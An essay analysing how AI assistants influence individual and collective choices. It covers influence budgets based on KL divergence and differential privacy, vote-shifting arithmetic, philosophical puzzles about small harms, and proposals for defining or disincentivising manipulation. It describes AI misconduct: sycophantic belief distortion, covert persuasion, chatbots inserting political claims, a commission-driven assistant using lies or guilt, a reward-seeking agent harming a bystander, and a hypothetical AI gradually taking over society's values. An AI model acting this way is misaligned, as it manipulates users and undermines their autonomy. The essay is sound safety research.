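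Based on these numbers, the share of people choosing an AI would settle at about 60% rather than reach 100%, if only the latest chat mattered and people always got the partner they chose. At that level, as many people would switch to an AI after talking to a human as would switch the other way. But longer use may have effects that this calculation misses. In the same paper's 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans only when the conversations were personal.

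*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the claim in its title on a three-week experiment with 1,400 American adults. The experiment compared a flattering AI with a challenging one, a neutral one and no AI, and people in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal problems. If Maya comes to find other people tiring, she will probably hear fewer arguments from her brother, and the assistant will influence her more easily.

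People can come to agree with an AI more often without their own judgement improving. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the rate of expressed agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month, while a measure of participants' independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The dialogues reduced belief in misinformation, so some of the extra agreement may have been justified. The increase would still make people more vulnerable if the AI later became less accurate.

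### Feedback loops

An assistant that learns from Maya's choices can exaggerate her leanings and feed them back to her. In a 2024 study of this kind of loop, the psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained an AI on people's slightly biased judgments of whether faces looked sad or happy. The AI exaggerated the bias, and other people who then worked with it became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people.

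Weak biases can also grow along a chain of human learners. In a 2007 experiment by Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky, each person learned the relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The chains started with different relationships, but most soon converged on a straight rising line. Every learner mildly expected such a line, and most of what contradicted it was lost as the answers passed from person to person. Maya and an assistant that adapts to her form a similar chain, taking turns as teacher and learner.

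Whether such a loop keeps increasing a person's lean depends on its strength. If the assistant's answers lean 50% further than Maya does, and she moves a tenth of the way towards them each week, her lean grows by 5% a week and doubles in about 14 weeks. If a tenth of her lean also fades each week, the fading outweighs the growth and her lean slowly disappears. The published experiments show that amplification occurs, but they don't measure both the growth and the fading in people who use an assistant for years.

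### The self-torturer

Maya might agree to each of the 100 conversations and still object to their combined effect on her. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case with this structure. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he can stay at his current setting or receive $10,000 to advance by one, but he can never go back. Every advance seems worth taking. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to be rid of the device.

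Most replies recommend that the man plan to stop at, say, setting 300, and then do so. But it is hard to explain why he shouldn't move to 301 when he gets there, since it still feels the same and pays $10,000. Quinn answers that a reasonable plan remains binding if the facts turn out as the man expected when he made it. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that the man can foresee he would regret abandoning the plan. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that neither answer covers a man who never makes a plan. If he takes the money every week and ends in agony, he has clearly gone wrong, even though he hasn't abandoned any plan.

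Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that the neighbouring settings are equally good. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in random order and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one up 4%. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra money will no longer make up for the added pain.

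Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that a similar puzzle arises without any hidden difference. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer, a smoker faces the same trade-off each time. They conclude that someone can act irrationally over a whole series of choices without making an irrational choice at any step. The man has a vague goal, a life without too much pain. No single advance defeats that goal, but he must sometimes turn down the money to achieve it, so reason permits him to.

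This solution has critics. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post, argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, so a little more pain is a little worse. Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* argues that the case does not justify revising the standard theory of rational choice if it is only an instance of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* accepts that each advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he therefore ought to take every one.

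White proposes that the man should be guided by a plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. This seems the most useful reply when applied to AI influence. Few people will ever set a limit on how far an assistant may shift their choices, but a developer could still ask what limit they would reasonably have set and hold the assistant to it.

The man knows from his pain that he has gone too far, and he would pay to go back. Maya, by contrast, may feel no regret at 98%, like Bob once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Her satisfaction at the end is therefore poor evidence that she would have agreed to the whole series.

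### Budgets for a lifetime

A total influence budget would work like a stopping point chosen in advance. To enforce one, a designer needs to know how the influence on separate choices combines. For KL divergence, the *chain rule* gives an exact answer:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ E[ D( P(cₜ | c₁…cₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(cₜ | c₁…cₜ₋₁) ) ]

P and Q are now the probabilities of a whole series of choices, with and without the assistant. Each term compares the probabilities of the next choice with and without the assistant, given the same earlier choices, and E averages over the earlier choices Maya makes with the assistant. If every term is below *k* bits, the total for *n* choices is below *nk* bits.

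For example, if the assistant moves 100 separate decisions from 50% to 51%, the total is 0.029 bits, the same as for moving one decision from 50% to 60%. But the 100 small shifts add one "yes" on average, while the large one adds a tenth of a "yes". Under a budget in bits, an assistant can therefore change more choices by shifting many decisions slightly than by shifting one decision a lot.

The chain rule does not limit the drift in the opening example. It requires Q to describe Maya without the assistant throughout, but a rolling baseline updates Q after every conversation to describe Maya as the assistant has already changed her. Small KL divergences between successive baselines put no useful limit on the divergence between the first and the last.

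*Differential privacy*, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data, provides a stricter rule. An analysis meets the standard with parameter ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The *basic composition theorem* states that *n* such analyses together have a parameter of at most *n*ε. If the assistant replaces the record and Maya's choices replace the results, 100 choices with ε = 0.04 each have a total parameter of at most 4. Any series of choices is then at most e⁴, or about 55, times as likely in one world as in the other. Unlike KL divergence, ε also adds up as a probability drifts. Maya's probability of declining falls by a factor of 28 over her 100 conversations, which is within the limit of 55.

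The *advanced composition theorem*, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, gives a lower total if one accepts a small probability δ that the bound fails:

total = ε √(2n ln(1/δ)) + nε(e^ε − 1)

With 100 choices, ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.001, the total is 1.65 instead of 4. It is lower because some choices in a series point to the assistant's presence and others point away from it, so the evidence partly cancels. This reduction doesn't apply to a drift, in which every conversation pushes the same choice in the same direction.

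### Carrying unspent allowance forward

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to keep language models from reproducing copyrighted books. It pairs a strong "risky" model, which may have memorised such books, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on text it may freely use. A budget limits how far the output may diverge from the safe model. For each word fragment, the method does the following.

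1. It computes both models' probabilities for the next fragment.
2. It finds the distribution closest to the risky model's that stays within the current allowance of KL divergence from the safe model's.
3. It draws the fragment from that distribution and records how much divergence it used.
4. It carries any unspent allowance forward to the next fragment.

If the basic allowance is 0.1 bits per step and the first nine steps use nothing, the tenth may use a full bit. He and colleagues prove that the whole text stays within the total budget. They also subtract a *prefix debt* at the start if the prompt looks like something the risky model has memorised, such as the opening of a famous novel. The allowance may then be zero for a while, so the output follows the safe model alone. In tests with six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models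 and kept the text nearly as fluent and factual as the risky model's.

For Maya, the safe model corresponds to Maya without the assistant. A debt could reduce the assistant's allowance at times when she is easy to sway, such as just after a bereavement. Carrying allowance forward would keep influence available for important decisions, as any total budget can, but it is also dangerous because an assistant allowed 0.001 bits a day could save 0.365 bits in a year, enough to raise the probability that she chooses a particular option in one decision from 50% to 84%.

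The analogy with people fails in several ways. He et al. can compute both distributions exactly at every step, and the safe model never changes. But nobody can run a copy of Maya without the assistant, so nobody knows how much of the budget a conversation has used. The text so far also contains everything that carries over between steps, whereas much of what a conversation changes in Maya stays in her memory and tastes and may not affect a choice for years.

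A text has a maximum length, so the designer can divide its budget by the number of steps, but nobody knows how many choices Maya has left. A text's budget also never refills, while much of an assistant's influence on Maya fades. If the budget for influencing her never refilled, a conversation she had forgotten by 30 could prevent the assistant from giving her a useful warning at 60.

The designer could let the budget refill as the influence fades, but would first have to measure how quickly it fades. To do that, a company would have to withhold the assistant from a random group of users, or give them one that avoids the subject, and compare them with everyone else. Velez and colleagues did this for eight weeks, but a lifetime budget would require such a group for decades.

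## Small influences on many people at once

A limit on an AI's influence over each person, even a lifetime limit, does not restrict its influence over what people decide together. Suppose a million people in Maya's city vote on whether to build a tram line. Each votes yes with probability 50%, independently of the others. An AI that they all use raises each person's probability to 50.1%.

1. Without the AI, yes gets 500,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500 votes.
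2. With the AI, the average is 501,000 votes and the standard deviation is practically the same.
3. The yes side therefore loses only if its vote falls two standard deviations below the average, which happens about 2% of the time.

The AI has raised the chance of a yes result from 50% to about 98%, yet it has shifted each voter by only 0.000003 bits, a ten-thousandth of the 0.029-bit cap. An auditor would need two groups of about 3.9 million people each to detect a shift of 0.1 points. That total of 7.8 million is nearly eight times the number of voters.

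### When voters follow the same news

This result depends heavily on the assumption that people vote independently. In practice they respond to the same events, such as a scandal at the tram company. Suppose that such events shift the yes share with a standard deviation of two percentage points, or 20,000 votes. A gain of 1,000 votes then raises the chance of a yes result only to about 52%.

| Push per voter | Chance that yes wins, independent voters | Chance that yes wins, shared swings of two points |
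|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 points | 98% | 52% |
| 0.5 points | nearly 100% | 60% |
| 1 point | nearly 100% | 69% |
| 2 points | nearly 100% | 84% |

An increase from 50% to 52% still means the push would change the result of about two in every hundred such votes. The push would matter more if the AI could wait until most of the news had arrived. If the polls are level at that point and only 0.2 points of shared uncertainty remain, the same push of 0.1 points raises the chance of a yes result from 50% to 69%. The push hardly matters in a lopsided vote. If yes is expected to get 46% of the vote, with swings of two points, the push raises its chance of winning from 2.3% to 2.6%.

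### Why the direction matters

The pushes add up only because they favour the same side. If the AI tossed a coin for each voter to decide the direction of a 0.1-point push, the expected gain for one side would typically be about one vote instead of 1,000. Advice from a million friends, each advising one voter, has a somewhat similar effect because the friends disagree with one another.

A single model that talks to a million voters is different, because any lean in its training or instructions can affect all its conversations. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, warns that if the model nudges people towards its own views, it could affect society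 far more than one person doing the same, and could make people's views more alike.

In Velez and colleagues' experiment on covert persuasion, the chatbot argued against whatever each user already thought, so it did not push everyone towards the same side. A company that wanted a particular result would argue for the same side with everyone. If every voter moved in the same direction by one point, the experiment's uncertain estimate of the effect, the tram line's chance would rise to 69%. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election, but they expect smaller ones on polarised issues and in prominent elections.

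### The harmless torturers

Can an influence be wrong if it is too small for anyone to notice? Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

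Parfit concludes that each torturer acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days, and he offers two explanations. One is that pain can increase imperceptibly, so each torturer inflicts a large total amount of pain by adding a little to the pain of a thousand people. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

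Parfit believes that imperceptible harms exist, but he prefers to object to what the torturers' acts do together. His reason is a case in which only one torturer comes to work one morning, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button once, with the same effect as before. Many people think he does nothing wrong. Anyone who agrees can't object to the original torturers on the ground that each adds a large total of pain.

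Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects the appeal to sets, arguing that belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that one's own act has any bad results. He appeals instead to a threshold. Most chicken purchases change nothing, but an occasional one causes the shop to order more. Each purchase therefore has a small chance of a large effect, and its expected harm can outweigh its benefit.

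The vote on the tram line has a threshold too. With shared swings of two points, one vote decides the result about once in 50,000 times. The AI changes a given person's vote once in 1,000 times, so its push on that person has a one in 50 million chance of changing the result. Across a million people, these chances add up to 2%, the same increase as in the table. Parfit similarly says people should not ignore tiny chances when an act affects a great many people or when someone takes the chance many times.

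Kagan argues that pain must have such a threshold too, although it seems not to. If the victim says he is not in pain at setting 0 and says he is at setting 1,000, his answer has to change between two neighbouring settings, so at least one button press changes how he feels. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, replies that the victim could consistently say both that a setting feels just like the last one and that he is now in pain. Neighbouring settings can all feel the same even when settings further apart feel different.

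The dispute continues. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post, agrees with Kagan that such cases are always misdescribed, because either many acts each make a very small difference or a few trigger a large one. Gunnemyr (2024) finds in *Making a vague difference* that the philosopher Julia Nefsky identified serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion was wrong.

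In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky also objects to Parfit's answer, asking what makes a torturer a member of the group that does the harm. If his button press changes nothing, he can say that it isn't one of the acts that hurt the victim. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for joint projects in which they intend to do their part, but drivers who together damage the climate have no joint project. Even when people do share a project, Nefsky doubts that taking part in it explains why they should stop if stopping would change nothing.

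Spiekermann proposes looking at the smallest groups of button presses that a victim could feel. A press contributes to expected harm if it belongs to such a group and it is uncertain whether the other presses in the group will happen. If the other 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons, the last press makes no difference, and Spiekermann would permit it.

Most of these difficulties disappear if one system performs all the acts. Spiekermann observes that the problem is much harder when the acts come from different people, because one person's acts can be judged together. We can judge a driver's emissions over a whole year, for example, even if a single short drive does no perceptible harm. An AI that talks to every voter is like a torturer who presses all thousand buttons. Its developer also makes a single decision to release a model with a certain lean, which is expected to shift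 1,000 votes. Someone who rejects Parfit's appeal to sets can therefore still object to the AI's policy as a whole. The problem returns if fifty companies each serve 20,000 of the voters, since each company shifts only 20 votes and can say that its share would not have mattered.

The torturer analogy shows that tiny influences can matter in total, but not that the total is harmful. Severe pain is bad for every victim, whereas a tram line may be a good idea.

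### Evidence of a shared lean

Experiments with writing assistants show that a biased model can shift many people's opinions in the same direction. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society while a model suggested text. Those whose model was critical of social media afterwards expressed a more negative view of its effect on society, by 0.19 standard deviations.

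In two experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that biased autocomplete suggestions moved people's attitudes towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

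In those experiments, the researchers chose the bias. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether models have biases of their own. They asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning, and scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When one of Google's models improved posts on six of the topics, it made them more favourable on five and less favourable on atheism.

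The biases were largely similar across model families, perhaps because the models had learned from much of the same internet text. This suggests that different companies' models may be pushing their users in the same direction. The biases were only moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, and on atheism the two had opposite signs.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts. In each round, a person's opinion becomes

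new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' posts after AI editing

where λ is the person's stubbornness. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.50 and the AI pulls each post 5% of the way towards 0.70, so that a neutral post reads as 0.51. If λ is 0.2, the average opinion settles at about 0.533, more than three times the shift in the first edited post. If λ is 0.5, it settles at about 0.51, with no amplification. Simulations on data from real social networks also showed that small biases can grow, but the size of the effect depends on how much people rely on others' posts. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, argue more generally that social dynamics could amplify hidden influences from the way companies develop AI.

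Other studies find that AI assistance makes people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes several of them. In one, writing with a model made different authors' argumentative essays less varied. In another, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar. An analysis of 880,000 texts found that AI assistance left the core content the same but made the writing more uniform. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that writing becomes more alike even when people use models from different companies. It also cites a finding that AI multiplies individual scientists' output and citations by three to five while narrowing the range of topics science covers.

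Growing similarity between essays is weaker evidence that an AI is pushing people's opinions in the same direction. Essays could become more alike in style while their writers still disagree about the death penalty. Opinions could also become more alike without favouring either side, if people at both extremes moved towards the middle.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

A shared political lean can influence few conversations if people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that about half a percent of American conversations with Claude are about politics, a share close to that of home furnishing, and that only 3% of those political conversations end in advice or a recommendation. The share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000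 American conversations in September 2026, of which about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one voter who did get a recommendation. Claude advised her to vote for Karen Bass, the incumbent mayor, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. If a chatbot had 100 million American conversations a day and 0.01% of them included such a request, it would receive 10,000 of these requests daily. One example isn't enough to tell whether the answers would favour the same candidates.

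*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured a broader kind of influence, *disempowerment potential*, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Disempowerment potential is the risk that a conversation distorts a person's beliefs, replaces their value judgments or leads them to act against their own values. A model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and on a test set more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

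| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations | Number per day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the person had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1% in software development. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so training a model on such ratings could make the problem worse.

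These harms can affect many people without pushing society in one direction. Claude most often distorted beliefs by flattering users and confirming what they already thought. It confirmed some users' fears of persecution and others' belief that they were prophets. A limit on the average shift in opinion could miss both kinds of harm.

Sharma and colleagues nonetheless suggest a way for such cases to affect society as a whole. They draw on an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that people will lose control of the economy and culture as AIs replace them in important roles. Before AIs replace them, people who work with AI assistants may outcompete those who work alone. If the work they produce with AI reflects their values poorly, so will more of the economy and culture, even if no AI intended it.

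### Changing a society's values openly

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, suggests in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* that an AI that wanted to change society's values might do better by promoting its own straight away. People often imagine that it would instead hide them until it could take over the world. An AI that wanted more red stripes near the letter X, for example, could design a flag, write articles or invent slang. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could also take its values for granted in those conversations or imply that the elite shared them.

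Grace argues that winning over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future to an AI, and would be far more likely to succeed than a takeover. An AI that did this would be easier to notice than one that waited for a chance to take over. But people could also lose much of what they care about before any AI could seize power.

Grace doubts that the outcome would always be bad. If people enjoyed talking to each other and an AI gradually changed their symbols to suit its own odd tastes, both might gain. A commenter on the post objected that stripes are a harmless example, and that an AI might want people to spend all their time making them. Grace acknowledges that the argument works best for superficial preferences. Only some of the methods are open, since an AI that merely implies that the elite hold certain values gives people little to argue with.

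Limits on individual influence would do little to stop a gradual change of this kind. Suppose AI makes each generation three percentage points more likely than the last to hold some value. After five generations the value has gained 15 points, although no individual has shifted by more than three. Even comparing each person to a fixed baseline would not reveal the change, because children grow up with values that AI has already changed.

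### What a collective limit would measure

The strictest remedy is a *collective budget*, which limits the KL divergence between everyone's choices, taken together, with the AI and without it. The divergence for any result that depends on those choices can't be larger. With a budget of 0.029 bits for the whole city, the AI could raise the chance of a yes result from 50% to at most 60%, even if voters followed the same news. Moving a million independent voters from 50% to 50.1% would take 2.9 bits, a hundred times the budget.

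But moving a single voter from 50% to 60% would use up the whole budget, so the AI could give almost no useful advice. The budget also penalises pushes in opposite directions as much as pushes in the same direction. To enforce the budget, someone would have to know each person's baseline and how people's votes depend on one another.

A limit on the sum over users would be more practical. The auditor would add up the shifts on one issue, counting those towards yes as positive and towards no as negative. The shifts from good advice that moves people in different directions would mostly cancel out. The auditor would need only the average shift, but even that is hard to measure precisely. With 100,000 people in each group, an auditor could reliably detect shifts of about 0.6 points or more. A push of that size would raise the tram line's chance to 62% even with shared swings of two points.

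An AI could also get around such a limit by pushing people towards one party in close districts and towards the other in safe ones, so that the shifts sum to zero. Like a cap on individual influence, the limit would count shifts the AI caused by reporting true news, such as that the cost of the tram line had doubled.

If people used several different systems, the pushes could cancel without anyone measuring each user. With ten equally popular models whose leans were the same size but in random directions, the typical net gain would fall from 1,000 votes to about 316. If the correlation between any two models' leans were 0.5, it would fall only to about 742. A regulator would therefore have to measure how similar the models' leans are, as well as count the companies. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across five model families, which suggests that competition alone would not produce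 enough variety.

A single company could also provide variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly use an assistant. Whether they converge on one style or keep their own depends on whether the assistant is shared or personalised, and on whether it learns from their writing. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares a pair of assistants with different roles to a single general one. Several assistants may offer writers a wider range of ideas, but may also distract them. Personalisation could also create feedback loops in people's opinions.

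Public audits of a model's average direction seem the most feasible remedy, because outsiders can run them without experimenting on voters. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to posts. On abortion, Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. They traced the difference to one guideline that X had given the model and could change for all users at once.

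Such an audit measures how far the text leans, not how many votes it changes. For edited posts, the original text is a natural baseline. For questions such as "Should the city build the tram?", the auditor must decide what a neutral answer would be, and an answer that favours one side may reflect the facts. Auditors would also need to imitate ordinary users with long histories, since a personalised assistant may answer a new test account differently.

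## Whether the amount of influence is the right thing to limit

Suppose that the assistant can bring Maya from 50% to 40% by correctly telling her what rents are in the new city, by falsely claiming that there is a crime wave there, or by spending several evenings making her feel guilty about leaving her parents. Each method uses up exactly the cap of 0.029 bits.

A cap can therefore block true warnings and allow lies. True news that the employer hasn't paid its staff for two months might bring Maya to 20%, a shift of 0.28 bits, which is nearly ten times the cap. A lie that brings her to 45% shifts her by only 0.007 bits, a quarter of the cap. Raising the cap would allow bigger lies, and lowering it would block more warnings. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes makes the same objection to rules that minimise an AI's impact.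 Good advice and manipulation can both have a large impact on a person's goals, so the size of the impact doesn't distinguish them.

Banning false statements would not be enough to prevent manipulation, because true statements can also be used to manipulate people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who keeps a friend off a plane by telling him about real recent crashes. They also mention graphic pictures of what smoking does, which may tell smokers nothing new but don't clearly manipulate them. An alternative is to tell the AI not to manipulate people, but this works only if "manipulate" has a definite meaning for the AI.

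### Byrnes's argument against relying on the word

Byrnes doubts that it does. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People can't predict each other's movements in detail, but they can often predict the result. When someone reaches for a cup of coffee, the exact path of her hand is a surprise, but it is no surprise that she ends up drinking. People call the predictable result what she wants.
2. In the everyday picture of free will, nothing causes this wanting. It starts in the person. Finding an earlier cause feels like a loss of freedom, as when someone learns that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want food.
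3. People call an action manipulated if its causes seem to lead back to somebody else's will. If a man presses a button because a colleague lied about what it does, they trace the press to the colleague.
4. The picture is false. Even a person's deepest desires have causes in biology and circumstances, and other people can change some of these.
5. The better an AI can predict people, the more of these causes it sees. Everything Maya wants then looks like the result of something outside her, including what the assistant said or left out, and it becomes unclear what "not manipulating her" would mean.
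6. Byrnes expects a capable AI to end up with concepts that match the world, and with goals that attach to those concepts. A goal of not manipulating people may therefore fail to restrain it.

Byrnes compares the AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no use for the idea of letting the rocks be themselves. An AI might keep the everyday idea of manipulation but not use it for planning. Similarly, the moon seems to follow Byrnes when he walks at night, but he would use other models to plan lunar trajectories at NASA.

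He adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval. People who become good at changing what others want tend to use the skill fully and call it inspiration or leadership. An AI could likewise shift a society's norms towards its own goal while classifying each step as helpful counsel.

Byrnes presents his conclusion as a guess about a hypothetical AI with motives modelled on the human brain, and he declines to say whether it applies to language models. The sixth step seems the weakest to me, because many people believe that every choice has prior causes and still refuse to manipulate their friends. Byrnes grants that people keep using the everyday picture after rejecting it in theory, and that an early AI might too, but he doubts that this would last as the AI's models of people improved.

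### Replies to Byrnes

Some commenters on the post think the idea of manipulation still makes sense without uncaused wills. One describes deception as causing someone to hold false beliefs and act on them to the deceiver's advantage. Byrnes replies that a single case may be described without mentioning free will, but that this one relies on two other ideas he had already considered. One is that the deceiver is steering towards what the victim will want, and the other is that an observer on the victim's side would disapprove. The commenter's description also doesn't cover the evenings of guilt, since they need not give Maya any false beliefs.

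Another commenter proposes judging persuasion by who benefits. It would count as counsel if it is good for the listener, and as manipulation if it is bad for the listener and good for the speaker. The commenter measures benefit by evolutionary fitness, which few people would accept as a measure of Maya's interests. Using her own preferences instead brings back the original problem, because the assistant may have changed them.

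The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a usable definition probably exists. He assumes that a general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones and passing each to another copy of its problem-solver. A copy working on one subgoal could often do better by taking over a copy working on another. If the copies did this all the time, the system would never finish anything complicated. Any general intelligence built this way must therefore have some method of stopping its copies from manipulating each other, and Wentworth suspects that such systems converge on a natural one. He concedes that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", since it leaves the method unknown.

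Byrnes answers with the example of someone who wants to wear a wet sweater in ten minutes. A part of the mind that cared only about drying it might choose the hottest dryer setting and then, because the sweater will shrink, delete the goal of looking nice. He thinks the mind has no such separate parts, so this doesn't happen. A person working on one step of a plan still has the rest in mind, like someone looking at one corner of a large painting. The only lesson for AI is then the obvious one, that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop ideas that would offend him.

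Wentworth corrects the example, saying that the sweater-drying part would take attention away from the other goal rather than delete it, and that this does happen to people who get so absorbed in a subtask that they forget its purpose. Byrnes agrees that it happens and says that people later notice the failure and learn from it. A third commenter thinks Wentworth's point holds even for a mind that does one thing at a time. For example, someone who needs to buy food will set a reminder, but won't consider making himself vomit to get hungrier and buy more.

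Even if Wentworth is right, the method may not protect Maya. The parts of one mind serve the same final goal, and a mind whose parts wasted effort trying to take each other over would perform badly, but an assistant could manipulate a user without performing any worse. Byrnes makes a related point about a proposal by Jacob Cannell. As Byrnes reads it, Cannell hopes that an AI will learn to protect itself from manipulation and then extend the idea to people. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will resist any change to that goal simply because a change would mean fewer paperclips. People are still working out what they want, and their dislike of manipulation has to do with how that process goes. The AI would learn little about this from protecting its own goal.

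### Limiting what the AI can gain

A designer can avoid having to define manipulation by making sure that the AI gains nothing from it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an AI has this incentive over a variable if it can raise its score by influencing that variable. The designer can check for one by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no path leads from the AI's decision through the variable to the score, the AI has no such incentive.

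Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. The posts it chooses affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks. The recommender may therefore gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if these make clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes would not increase the recommender's reward.

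*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this idea. It calls a part of the world, such as political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by steering it deliberately. The designer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the AI gets no credit for effects that pass through the delicate part.

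In their simplest test, an agent walks to an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. The modified agent scores its plans as if he were still on the path, so pushing him gains it nothing and it takes the long way. But if he ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. The modified agent isn't trying to keep him where he is, whereas an agent under a cap on influence would have to.

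This would deal with the assistant that earns a commission if Maya moves. If the designer declares her decision delicate, the assistant gains nothing by changing it, so it has no incentive to use either the small lie or the campaign of guilt. The designer doesn't need to set a permitted amount of influence, because no amount is rewarded.

However, the rule doesn't restrict side effects, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. They add that their diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommenders serving ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Users' preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, and accuracy hardly fell. But preferences still drifted to some extent, even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning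 that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but not when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but they know of no way to prove it. The content that most interests a user might also happen to radicalise him.

Byrnes has a different objection. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them, and that nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. He wants the AI to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and looks for a better way to explain. Such an AI is steering people's beliefs, which are hard to separate from their desires. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue similarly that software that chooses the order of maths exercises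 would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe.

The best reply in the comments proposes that the AI try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, without trying to affect what they finally decide. If they understood an argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would stop there. Farquhar and colleagues' method could express this rule. The designer would reward the assistant if Maya could answer questions about rents and contracts, and would treat her decision about the job as delicate. The assistant could then have an incentive to teach her without having one to influence whether she moves.

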